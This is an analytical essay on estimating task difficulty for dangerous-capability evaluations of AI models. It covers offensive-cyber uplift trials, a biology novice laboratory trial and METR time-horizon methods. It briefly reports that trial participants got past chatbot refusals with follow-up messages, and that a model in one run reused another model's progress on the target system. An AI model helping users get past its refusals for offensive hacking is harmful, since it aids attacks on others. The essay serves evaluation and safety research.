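Counting the steps testers complete helps to distinguish the difficulty of tasks that nearly everyone fails. Two tasks may have the same success rate even if most testers get stuck at the ninth of ten steps on one and at the first step on the other. *Script Kiddie Uplift* uses step counts to compare novices who had code from AI models with novices who had only the internet. In 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A study of that size might well have missed the difference if it had compared only full completions.

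Step records make later steps look easier than they would be for the whole group, because only people who pass the early steps attempt the later ones.

### RAND's trial of cyberattack tasks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, a research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background, but did not include expert hackers. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up a complete attack. The chains involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, and half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's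 Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Only results from the half of participants without AI access can show how hard the chains are for people. The other half's results also depend on how helpful 2025 chatbots were and how often they refused. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without access to an AI chatbot, so those chains were close to impossible for people at these skill levels to complete within eight hours. The trial can't show whether an expert would have needed one hour or forty.

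More people completed the easiest chain, where AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, though the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. These differences don't determine how hard the chain was. An 18-point uplift could be a rise from 2% to 20% or from 60% to 78%, and the chain would be 4.3 units harder for unaided novices in the first case.

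The larger figure for novices also doesn't show that they benefited more. On the logistic scale, a rise from 20% to 38% is 0.9 units, slightly less than the 1.0 units for a rise from 92% to 97%. If most technical participants could already complete the easiest chain, they might have had room to improve by little more than 5 points.

Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have given people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. This suggests that some of the unaided novices who failed got stuck at the start of the chain and never reached its harder parts.

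Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even with random assignment, comparing times only among finishers isn't a fair test, because AI access can change who finishes. Suppose that without AI only the two best novices finish, in three hours each. With AI, the same two finish in two hours each, and six weaker novices finish in six hours each. The average time among finishers rises from three hours to five, although the AI slowed nobody down.

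### The retest with Claude Code

In 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model run commands on a computer. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each CTF challenge in under an hour. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. At the rates METR paid its testers, one person's eight hours would have cost $400 to $800. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with hung processes.

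The retest shows that a difficulty estimate can be badly misleading when it comes from the wrong reference population. For the hypothetical task that two of 80 testers solve, suppose the two each needed five hours and the rest worked for eight. A constant-rate fit would give a median solution time of about 220 hours. Lyptus Research put the hacking horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours. With METR's average slope, a model with that horizon has a 2% chance of success on a 220-hour task. If an expert could do the task in one hour, and the evaluator used that as the time rating, the predicted chance would be 72%.

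The retest is therefore evidence against using novices' failures to predict a model's failures. It is much weaker evidence against using experts' times, because RAND's trial didn't measure them.

The retest used newer models, but it also differed from the trial in other ways. In the trial, people used AI as a chatbot and had to understand its suggestions and carry them out. In the retest, Claude Code could run a command, read the error message and try again without waiting for a person. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of giving them direct control. Testing a 2025 model in Claude Code, or having new participants use a 2026 model as a chatbot, would help separate the two.

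The measures of success also differed. The human results give the share of all participants who succeeded, whereas the models could be said to have solved every challenge even if they had solved each one only once in several runs. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired. It is also a flaw in measuring difficulty, because the second model had an easier task than the human participants did. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target to its original state before each attempt.

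The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but nobody tested it with novices. A novice might not notice that a process had hung, or might give up when the first run failed.

Nobody defended the targets in either the trial or the retest. The researchers recommend tests with active defenders, because models were close to solving everything in the simpler setting. Later results support their concern. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in every completed run, though that network also had no human defenders.

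### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology provides a more detailed record of people failing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and could make as many attempts as they liked.

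The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed it, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

The table gives the results for each task, calculated where necessary from the reported differences and ratios. The difficulty estimates use only the group without AI. They are in logistic units relative to the novices' ability, and treat all novices as equally able.

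| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difficulty for unaided novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | −1.2 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | −0.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 1.5 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 2.0 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 2.7 |
| Core sequence | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 2.7 |

The novices were clearly not equally able. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, about 1% of people without AI would have completed all three, rather than 6.6%. The gap is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. But five of the nine people who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with nine of the other 67. A few people did well at several hard tasks, perhaps because they were more skilled or more persistent.

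The order in which tasks became available also affects the estimates. Only the 42 people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and 21% of them succeeded. Counting only those 42 would lower the task's estimated difficulty from 2.0 to 1.3, but they were a stronger group, so neither figure is simply correct. RNA quantification may look like the hardest task partly because it didn't become available until session 23, which left only 17 sessions. Of the 76 people without AI, 12 missed too many sessions or dropped out. Among the 64 who attended regularly, the success rate for cell culture was 62.5%.

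Hong and colleagues also set a milestone for each of the four main tasks. In the group without AI, 49 people reached the cell culture milestone and 42 of them completed the task. For cloning the figures were 18 and 14, and for RNA quantification they were 7 and 5. Most failures therefore happened before the milestones, which the researchers acknowledge came fairly late. They also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them.

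Participants can succeed at a task without reaching its milestone. In virus production, 14 people with AI succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, which used a different measurement. After the study, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers lowered the yield required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied too little of one material for participants to reach the original. As with RE-Bench's pass marks, the success rate partly depends on where the evaluator sets the standard.

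The results were well below what experts had expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people without AI would complete the core sequence, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12%. The researchers' assumption for cell culture, 53%, was close to the actual 55%, but their assumption for cloning, 58.5%, was more than three times the actual rate. The same team's estimates for the same novices can therefore be accurate for one task and far off for another.

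These low rates also make uplift hard to measure. For the core sequence, the ratio of success with AI to success without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have greatly reduced success or doubled it. An analysis that pooled all five tasks gave a ratio of about 1.4, also with wide uncertainty. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the 5.2% success rate with AI is not a sound estimate for people with current models, but the 6.6% rate without AI doesn't depend on any model and should stay useful for longer.

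### Expert scores on virology questions

Evaluators also measure biological difficulty with written questions, which are much cheaper than laboratory trials. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a new AI model's results on the test. Many questions include images, so an expert score for the whole test isn't a fair standard for a model that, like Beam, answered only the text questions.

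According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the human experts who took this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Each question contains 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement. The paper cites an earlier finding that the leading reasoning model of the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

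Experts get low scores on this kind of test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that a score of 31% on a companion test about human pathogens is above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields. The scoring rule explains much of this, so low scores don't necessarily mean that specialists don't know their subject. An expert who independently judges each statement with 80% accuracy gets a five-statement question entirely right only 33% of the time (0.8^5). With 90% accuracy per statement, the score is 59%. A modest advantage in knowledge can therefore produce large differences in score and rank.

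Matching questions to each expert's field makes the comparison with models more demanding, but it also changes who the models are compared with. A typical virologist who answered every question would probably score lower.

### Accuracy, laboratory success and elapsed time

Good answers to written questions don't guarantee success in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices many of the same AI models that Hong and colleagues used, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. They also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, access to similar models made no significant difference to completion of the core sequence.

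The studies don't contradict each other, because they had different participants and tasks. A written question supplies the problem and a list of possible answers, whereas people in the laboratory had to notice the problem themselves, choose materials and work with their hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A task can have a high failure rate because it involves one obscure fact that most experts don't know, or because the testers are novices attempting steps that any trained technician does every day.

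Written protocols are an intermediate case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* cites another result from that report, that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Like the 18-point gain in RAND's trial, that figure doesn't measure how difficult the task is. Transformer also quotes AISI's finding, from internal studies, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model. This is more favorable to novices than Hong and colleagues' result, perhaps because the tasks or the help people received differed.

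Elapsed time is the least useful of these measures in biology. In the laboratory trial, the median time to succeed at cell culture without AI was 45 calendar days, during which participants also worked on other tasks and had to wait for cells to grow, however quickly they made decisions. For cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, fewer than half the participants succeeded, so these tasks have no median time to success.

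The average time within the limit, which counts unfinished attempts up to the deadline, can be calculated for every task but can be misleading. Without AI, it was 39.3 days for cell culture and 22.9 for RNA quantification. RNA quantification appears quicker, even though only 7% of people completed it, because participants had only 23.4 days to attempt it, compared with 53.2 for cell culture.

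## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI models

A human time rating helps to interpret a model's score only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Difficulty for novices can be a very poor guide to difficulty for models, as in RAND's retest, where Claude Code solved challenges that most participants had failed. Skilled testers' times predict model results much better, though more reliably across a whole suite than on any one task.

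### How well human time predicts success on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues compared each task's time rating with the average success rate of the models they tested. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates (R² is 0.80 in their text and 0.83 on their chart). They describe each data point as one task, not a group of tasks of similar length, which makes the figure more impressive because grouping would have averaged out much of the scatter. But each success rate is an average over 16 models, with about eight runs per model, so the fit shows much less about how one model will do on one task.

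R² also depends on how much the tasks vary in length, and METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Suppose they cover that range evenly on a log scale and human time explains 80% of the variation. With the same slope and scatter, human time would explain only about 19% of the variation among tasks of 30 minutes to 8 hours. Part of METR's 80% comes from the single-step tasks, which models from GPT-3.5 onward almost always get right. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks.

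Even over the full range, an R² of 0.80 allows large errors on single tasks. If the tasks' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The predictions would then be off by more than 13 points for roughly one task in three, and by more than 27 points for one in 20.

Testing more models doesn't remove the errors that come from estimating a task's difficulty from human completion times. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks with the same time rating vary widely in difficulty for models, and that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Task length explains some of that correlation, but a task that is unusually hard for its length tends to be hard for all the models.

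Some of the apparent gap between human and model difficulty comes from error in the human times. METR estimates that a single baseline can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If a task rated at one hour really takes three, a model with a one-hour horizon and METR's average slope will succeed on it 28% of the time instead of the predicted 50%. The task will look unexpectedly hard for AI only because its time rating is too low.

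### Task properties other than length

Kwa and colleagues suspected that models do worse on tasks that are less tidy than typical benchmark tasks. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving each task one point for each of 16 properties it had. For example, a task got a point if it involved a resource that could run out, if an early mistake was likely to do permanent damage, or if the environment changed while the solver worked. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered the models' average success by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

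This matters for dangerous capabilities because METR's tasks are fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 points for messiness with none above 8. The researchers judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. An attack on a defended company network would probably score high too, since defenders respond and one careless step can lock the attacker out. If the relationship between messiness and success held for such tasks, three extra points would cut a predicted success rate of 60% to about 36%. However, messiness did not slow progress. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

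The researchers chose the 16 properties partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may look larger than it is. They also warned that corrections based on messiness might work less well for later models.

In 2026 another researcher used task data from METR to search for properties that explain the remaining variation. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded it on about 25 properties, such as whether the solver can check its score with little effort and whether the task requires a new idea. The researcher compared these grades with the gaps between the actual success rates of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the rates predicted from their time horizons.

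The three properties that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Only one other property, whether a solver could succeed just by combining known approaches, was significant, and then barely and on one of three measures. The researcher still thinks that such properties matter and suspects that the method was too weak to detect them. METR's tasks may be too alike, GPT-5.4's grades may be poor, and errors in the human times add noise. The null result therefore doesn't refute the messiness finding, which came from different models and human graders. But evaluators still lack a reliable checklist for spotting tasks whose time ratings will be misleading.

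### Computer-use tasks that people find easy

Outside software, human time can be a worse guide to difficulty for AI models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks in which an AI agent operates a desktop computer. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, some of which arrive while it works. Two annotators timed each task and recorded how long a skilled user would need. The median was about 1.6 hours.

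The researchers called a task easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes and hard if it took them over two hours. They called it easy for agents if the average partial score of five models was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for agents.

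The pattern is in the expected direction, but the figures for easy tasks come from very few tasks. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the percentages fit only a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard. The 44.4% would then be four tasks out of nine, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 79%. The cut-offs, which the researchers call illustrative, also affect the result. If three strong models score 0.9 on a task and two weak ones score 0.2, the average is 0.62, and the task doesn't count as easy for agents even though the best models nearly finish it.

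GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, and no model fully completed any task over 163 minutes. Longer tasks were harder for agents here too, but even the short ones were hard. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which predicts 92% success on a 45-minute task using METR's average slope.

Strict scoring accounts for part of the difference. The tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passes each one independently 95% of the time would pass all 27 only 25% of the time. The rest comes from the skills the tasks require. In one booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving across the screen. A person can close it easily, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the window has moved by the time the agent clicks. The researchers conclude that time-horizon trends from software tasks apply only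 partly to general computer use.

Most hacking tasks in evaluations run in a text terminal, where the screen doesn't change between when the model reads it and when it acts, so this weakness matters less. It would matter in an attack through a graphical interface, such as fraud in a bank's web portal. An evaluator who applied a time horizon measured on software tasks would probably overestimate the model's chances there, at least for the models of mid-2026.

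### BRIDGE: estimating human times from model results

If difficulty for people and difficulty for models correlate closely enough, evaluators could use models' results to estimate how long tasks take people. Liu and colleagues aim to do this in *BRIDGE*, which combines item response theory with METR's time ratings.

They start with a table of which models solved which tasks. It covers METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and about half the cells are empty because nobody ran every model on every task. Where METR had run a model several times on a task, they count a success if at least half the runs succeeded. They then fit the two-parameter version of item response theory, in which a is the task's discrimination:

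P(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

To convert the resulting difficulties into hours, Liu and colleagues take the METR tasks, whose human times they know, and fit a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

This line explains 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. For a task that nobody has timed, the human time is read off the line. If a difficulty of 0 corresponded to 30 minutes, for example, a task with a difficulty of 2 would be rated at 30 × 2.26² minutes, or about two and a half hours.

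They argue for a straight line because models' abilities have risen steadily over the years while METR's horizons have grown exponentially, so ability should be proportional to the logarithm of the horizon. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it should also be proportional to log time. That explains why the line might hold on average, but it is no reason to expect individual tasks to lie close to it. The moving pop-up, for example, would lie far off it.

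Using item response theory matters because different models attempted different tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rating each task by the share of models that solved it. On Cybench, this made the predicted times much too short because a raw success rate doesn't account for the ability of the models that attempted the task.

The estimates also change little when results are missing. When the researchers deleted half of the available results and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. With 70% deleted, the correlation was still 0.94. However, this test can't show whether the estimated difficulties match how hard the tasks are for people.

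### How well BRIDGE's predictions hold up

On Cybench, the most relevant test for cyber evaluations, BRIDGE's predictions explained 45% of the variation in human times, and 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the human time. However, Liu and colleagues left out the tasks that no model had solved, which probably made the test easier.

A 92.3% hit rate and an R² of 0.45 are consistent only if the remaining tasks had fairly similar times, or if a few predictions were very far off. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the two figures imply that the human times had a log standard deviation of about 0.53. Guessing the same typical time for every task would then be accurate to within a factor of two for about 81% of them. On the full set of 40 tasks, whose times span a factor of 747, the same method would be that accurate for only about 21%. BRIDGE still does better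 than a constant guess, but by much less than the 92.3% hit rate suggests.

The exclusion also makes BRIDGE less useful to evaluators, who most need ratings for tasks at the edge of what models can do, which few or no models have solved. BRIDGE can rate a task only after some model has solved it, which is too late for an evaluator who wants to know in advance what a success would mean.

BRIDGE fits its line to METR's ratings, which are typical times, whereas the Cybench times are first solve times. If the line carried over perfectly to hacking, BRIDGE's predictions should have been several times longer than the first solve times, but they matched them. A Cybench task with a 30-minute first solve was therefore about as hard for the models as a METR task rated at 30 minutes, even though a typical professional might need several hours for the Cybench task. Models may be relatively good at CTF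 puzzles, or may have seen some of the solutions in training. Either way, an evaluator who read BRIDGE's output as the time METR's testers would need would probably get ratings that are much too short.

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's typical predictions rose with the annotators' four time categories, and it sorted tasks into those categories better than the simpler methods did. But the categories are an unreliable standard. When Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four tasks from the under-15-minute category, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code.

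Liu and colleagues also used BRIDGE to estimate how fast horizons are growing, and found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human times to set the scale that converts ability into hours.

### Predicting difficulty from the task description

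A cheaper approach is to estimate difficulty before any model or person attempts the task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) had a language model estimate how many minutes of active work an experienced person would need without AI, and compared its estimates with records for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an R² of about 0.42, similar to BRIDGE's on Cybench. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too long, so it supports the ranking of the problems but not the number of minutes.

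Other work predicts how hard a task will be for models rather than for people. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding benchmarks. It estimates abilities and difficulties from features of the models and tasks, so it can cover tasks that no model has tried. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, extended the idea to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including Cybench and HCAST. They predicted each task's difficulty as estimated with item response theory from the results of 497 AI agents.

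Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task from its description, then measured how uncertain smaller language models were about each successive word of that reasoning. They expected this uncertainty to be higher for harder tasks. A predictor that combined this measure with features such as the length and structure of the description produced estimates with a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual difficulties when it was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it had never seen. In a variant of the test, the predictor put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order about 68% of the time, or 60% for an unseen benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing.

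Those results are modest, and Krsteski and Meyer show why earlier ones may have looked better. Researchers had scored predictors by how often they gave a successful attempt a higher chance of success than a failed one. But successful attempts come disproportionately from strong agents, so a predictor can score well using only the agents' strength. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty scored 71.5%, and one that gave every task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 80.6%. One that used the actual difficulties scored 93.7%.

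They also suggest using the gap between predicted and observed difficulty to find faulty tasks. A task that proves much harder than its description suggests may be impossible to solve as written, and one that proves much easier may have been in the models' training data. They tried this on two SWE-bench tasks that an OpenAI audit had discussed. Agents solved the task with missing information only 9% of the time and the task with signs of contamination 72%. As expected, the first was harder than predicted and the second easier. But the predictor had given both tasks the same difficulty, so only the observed success rates distinguished them.

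### When model results can replace human times

Replacing some human measurements with model results would save money, especially on long tasks, because evaluators often already have results from dozens of models. A model can also attempt the same task many times from a fresh start, which a person can't. If the aim is only to forecast which tasks the next model will fail, earlier models' results are more direct evidence than human times, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

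However, a dangerous-capability evaluation usually has to compare the model with people. Suppose BRIDGE rates an untimed task at four hours because most models fail it, and then a new model succeeds. This shows that the new model is better than the old ones, but not that it can do work that takes a professional four hours. The task might take a person five minutes, like closing the moving pop-up, or it might take a week. Ratings derived from models also can't reveal that models have become unusually good at one kind of attack, because the method will assign those tasks shorter human times as models improve at them.

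For the same reason, evaluators can't use difficulty ratings derived from models' results to check whether difficulty for people predicts model failure. Those ratings will agree with the results they came from.

Model results are most useful for estimating the difficulty of tasks that fall between ones people have timed, within one domain and at lengths where some models succeed and others fail. Human testers are most worth paying for tasks that no model has solved, for new domains, and for any single task on which a safety decision depends. Model results can also help evaluators choose which of the remaining tasks to time. If a task is estimated to take people 30 minutes but is as hard for models as eight-hour tasks, a few human attempts would show whether the estimate is wrong or the task is hard only for models.

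## How difficulty estimates are kept calibrated

A time rating is calibrated if it matches how long a stated reference population would take under stated conditions. Suppose a task is rated at two hours for professional penetration testers who are new to the network and work without AI. The rating is calibrated if a different group of such testers, with the same instructions and tools, typically needs about two hours. The same rating could be far too long for the network's own administrators.

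A difficulty rating can become wrong after evaluators assign it. Someone may publish a walkthrough of the task, a new version of a hacking tool may automate the hardest step, or a new group of testers may be more experienced than the last. Evaluators therefore have to keep checking their ratings.

### The maintenance cycle

Evaluators first pilot a task by having a few people attempt it, to check whether it can be completed as written and whether the scoring program accepts correct solutions. They fix any defects and then collect new timed attempts, since times from the faulty version describe a different task. If an expert estimated the completion time beforehand, they compare that estimate with the measured time. They also give each new group of testers the same anchor tasks, and they re-rate a task when its content, the permitted tools or the tester group changes.

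Much of the public information about this work comes from METR (2026), which released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The table shows which steps evaluators have documented.

| Step | Status in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Pilot the task | Documented: METR checked that at least one person could complete each task in its original suite |
| Repair defects | Documented: METR removed 15 tasks and redefined 40 |
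| Collect fresh attempts | Partly documented: METR updated 26 human times, but its announcement doesn't say how many came from new attempts |
| Compare estimates with measurements | Documented by METR for technical tasks and by Vidgen and colleagues for office work |
| Repeat anchor tasks with new testers | Borrowed from educational testing |
| Re-rate after a change | Partly documented: METR updated the human times of 13 of the 40 redefined tasks |

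The other 27 redefined tasks kept their old time ratings. That is reasonable if METR only fixed a scoring error, but clearer instructions can also make a task quicker for people. To compare estimates with measurements, METR used tasks that had an estimate before anyone timed them. It concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

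### How anchor tasks separate faster testers from easier tasks

Schools face the same problem when a new class takes a new exam. If scores rise, the students may be better or the exam may be easier. Test designers find out which by including some questions from the previous exam.

In an invented example, last year's testers typically took 4 hours on an evaluator's tasks, and this year's testers typically take 2 hours on a new set. Both groups also attempt the same five anchor tasks, which typically took last year's testers 2 hours. This year's times on the anchors help show how much of the drop comes from easier tasks and how much from faster testers.

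| This year's typical time on the anchors | Speed compared with last year's testers | Time last year's testers would need for the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The same | 2 hours |
| 1.5 hours | 1.33 times as fast | 2.7 hours |
| 1 hour | Twice as fast | 4 hours |

If the anchors still take 2 hours, the new tasks are shorter. If the anchors take 1 hour, the new tasks are as long as the old ones and the testers are faster. If the anchors take 1.5 hours, the new tasks are somewhat shorter and the testers are somewhat faster, so the evaluator should rate the new tasks at 2.7 hours to keep them on last year's scale.

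Detecting a small difference in speed between groups takes many attempts. If times vary as much as METR's successful baselines do, 20 anchor attempts per group measure the ratio of speeds only to within a factor of about 1.6. Distinguishing a ratio of 1.33 from no difference takes about 57 attempts per group. At 2 hours per attempt and $100 an hour, that costs $11,400 per group. The number of attempts needed rises if each tester attempts several anchors, because a tester who is fast on one anchor tends to be fast on others.

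Anchor tasks work only if their difficulty stays the same from year to year. If this year's testers have read a walkthrough of the anchors, they will look faster than they are, and the evaluator will rate the new tasks as longer than they are. Using several anchors helps because if times on one fall much more than on the others, there is probably a problem with that task. The anchors should also vary in length, since a group that is faster on one-hour tasks may not be faster on ten-hour ones.

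METR has done something similar with AI models, by running the same models on its old and new suites. This shows how changing suites affected the models' horizons, but not whether the people who timed the two suites were equally fast.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

An error that scales every rating by the same factor changes the measured horizons but not their growth rate. If slow testers make every rating twice as long as it should be, true horizons of 1 and 4 hours appear as 2 and 8 hours, but the growth between them is still two doublings.

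Choosing the wrong reference population can cause this kind of error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that experts in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's ratings. He also compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with company figures for internal tasks. In the company figures, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Even a tenfold difference in speed between testers and experts would explain only part of these gaps. The remaining factor of three or four may arise because real work is messier than test tasks.

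An error that grows with task length also distorts the trend. Suppose that, with times in hours:

rated time = (true time)^1.2

| True time | Rated time |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 27.9 hours |

Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplier, so each true doubling appears as 1.2 doublings. If horizons truly double every 4.7 months, models take 18.8 months to go from 1 hour to 16 hours. Based on the ratings, they appear to go from 1 hour to 27.9 hours in that time, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. An exponent of 0.8 would make the doubling time look like 5.9 months.

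*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, tested how errors in METR's human times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. AI wrote nearly all the code, so an independent check would be useful.

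Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's rough correction for random error in the ratings, described earlier, lowers the strongest models' horizons by about 30%. Together, the two corrections would leave those horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher. They may not nearly cancel in practice, because METR's correction is very uncertain.

Stronger testers may have attempted the harder tasks, which might change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error. Suppose the people who timed the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the 1-hour tasks. The 16-hour tasks would be rated at 8 hours, so the four true doublings between 1 and 16 hours would look like three, and a 4.7-month doubling time would appear as 6.3 months. The concern is realistic because METR matched testers to tasks by expertise. Giving both groups the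 same anchor tasks would measure the difference in speed.

### METR's revisions in 2026

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and the number rated at 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

Adding more long tasks made the horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the number of long tasks with measured human times fell from 6 to 5, and the other 26 of the 31 have only estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite use expert estimates instead of measurements. Among the long tasks, the share is 84%.

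According to METR, a task lacks a measured time either because nobody was asked or chose to attempt it, or because nobody who tried succeeded. Both are more likely for long tasks, especially because METR usually limits paid time to eight hours. When a task has no measured time, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert.

METR tested how much its results depend on very long ratings by reducing every rating above 8 hours to exactly 8. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. This is some evidence that the horizons don't depend mainly on a few huge overestimates, but the test wouldn't catch a 2-hour task rated at 6 hours.

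The new suite changed both individual horizon estimates and the overall trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023.

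METR could check that explanation by using the 102 tasks it carried over unchanged as anchors. If the trend on those tasks alone were still 165 days, the faster growth would come from the new or revised tasks. But 66 of the 102 are probably the single-step tasks that take seconds, which leaves only about 36 longer ones, a small sample for measuring the strongest models.

METR also checked the effect of the new software by running some models in both environments. On the new tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. On the old tasks, it was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. The confidence intervals are wide enough that much of this difference could be noise.

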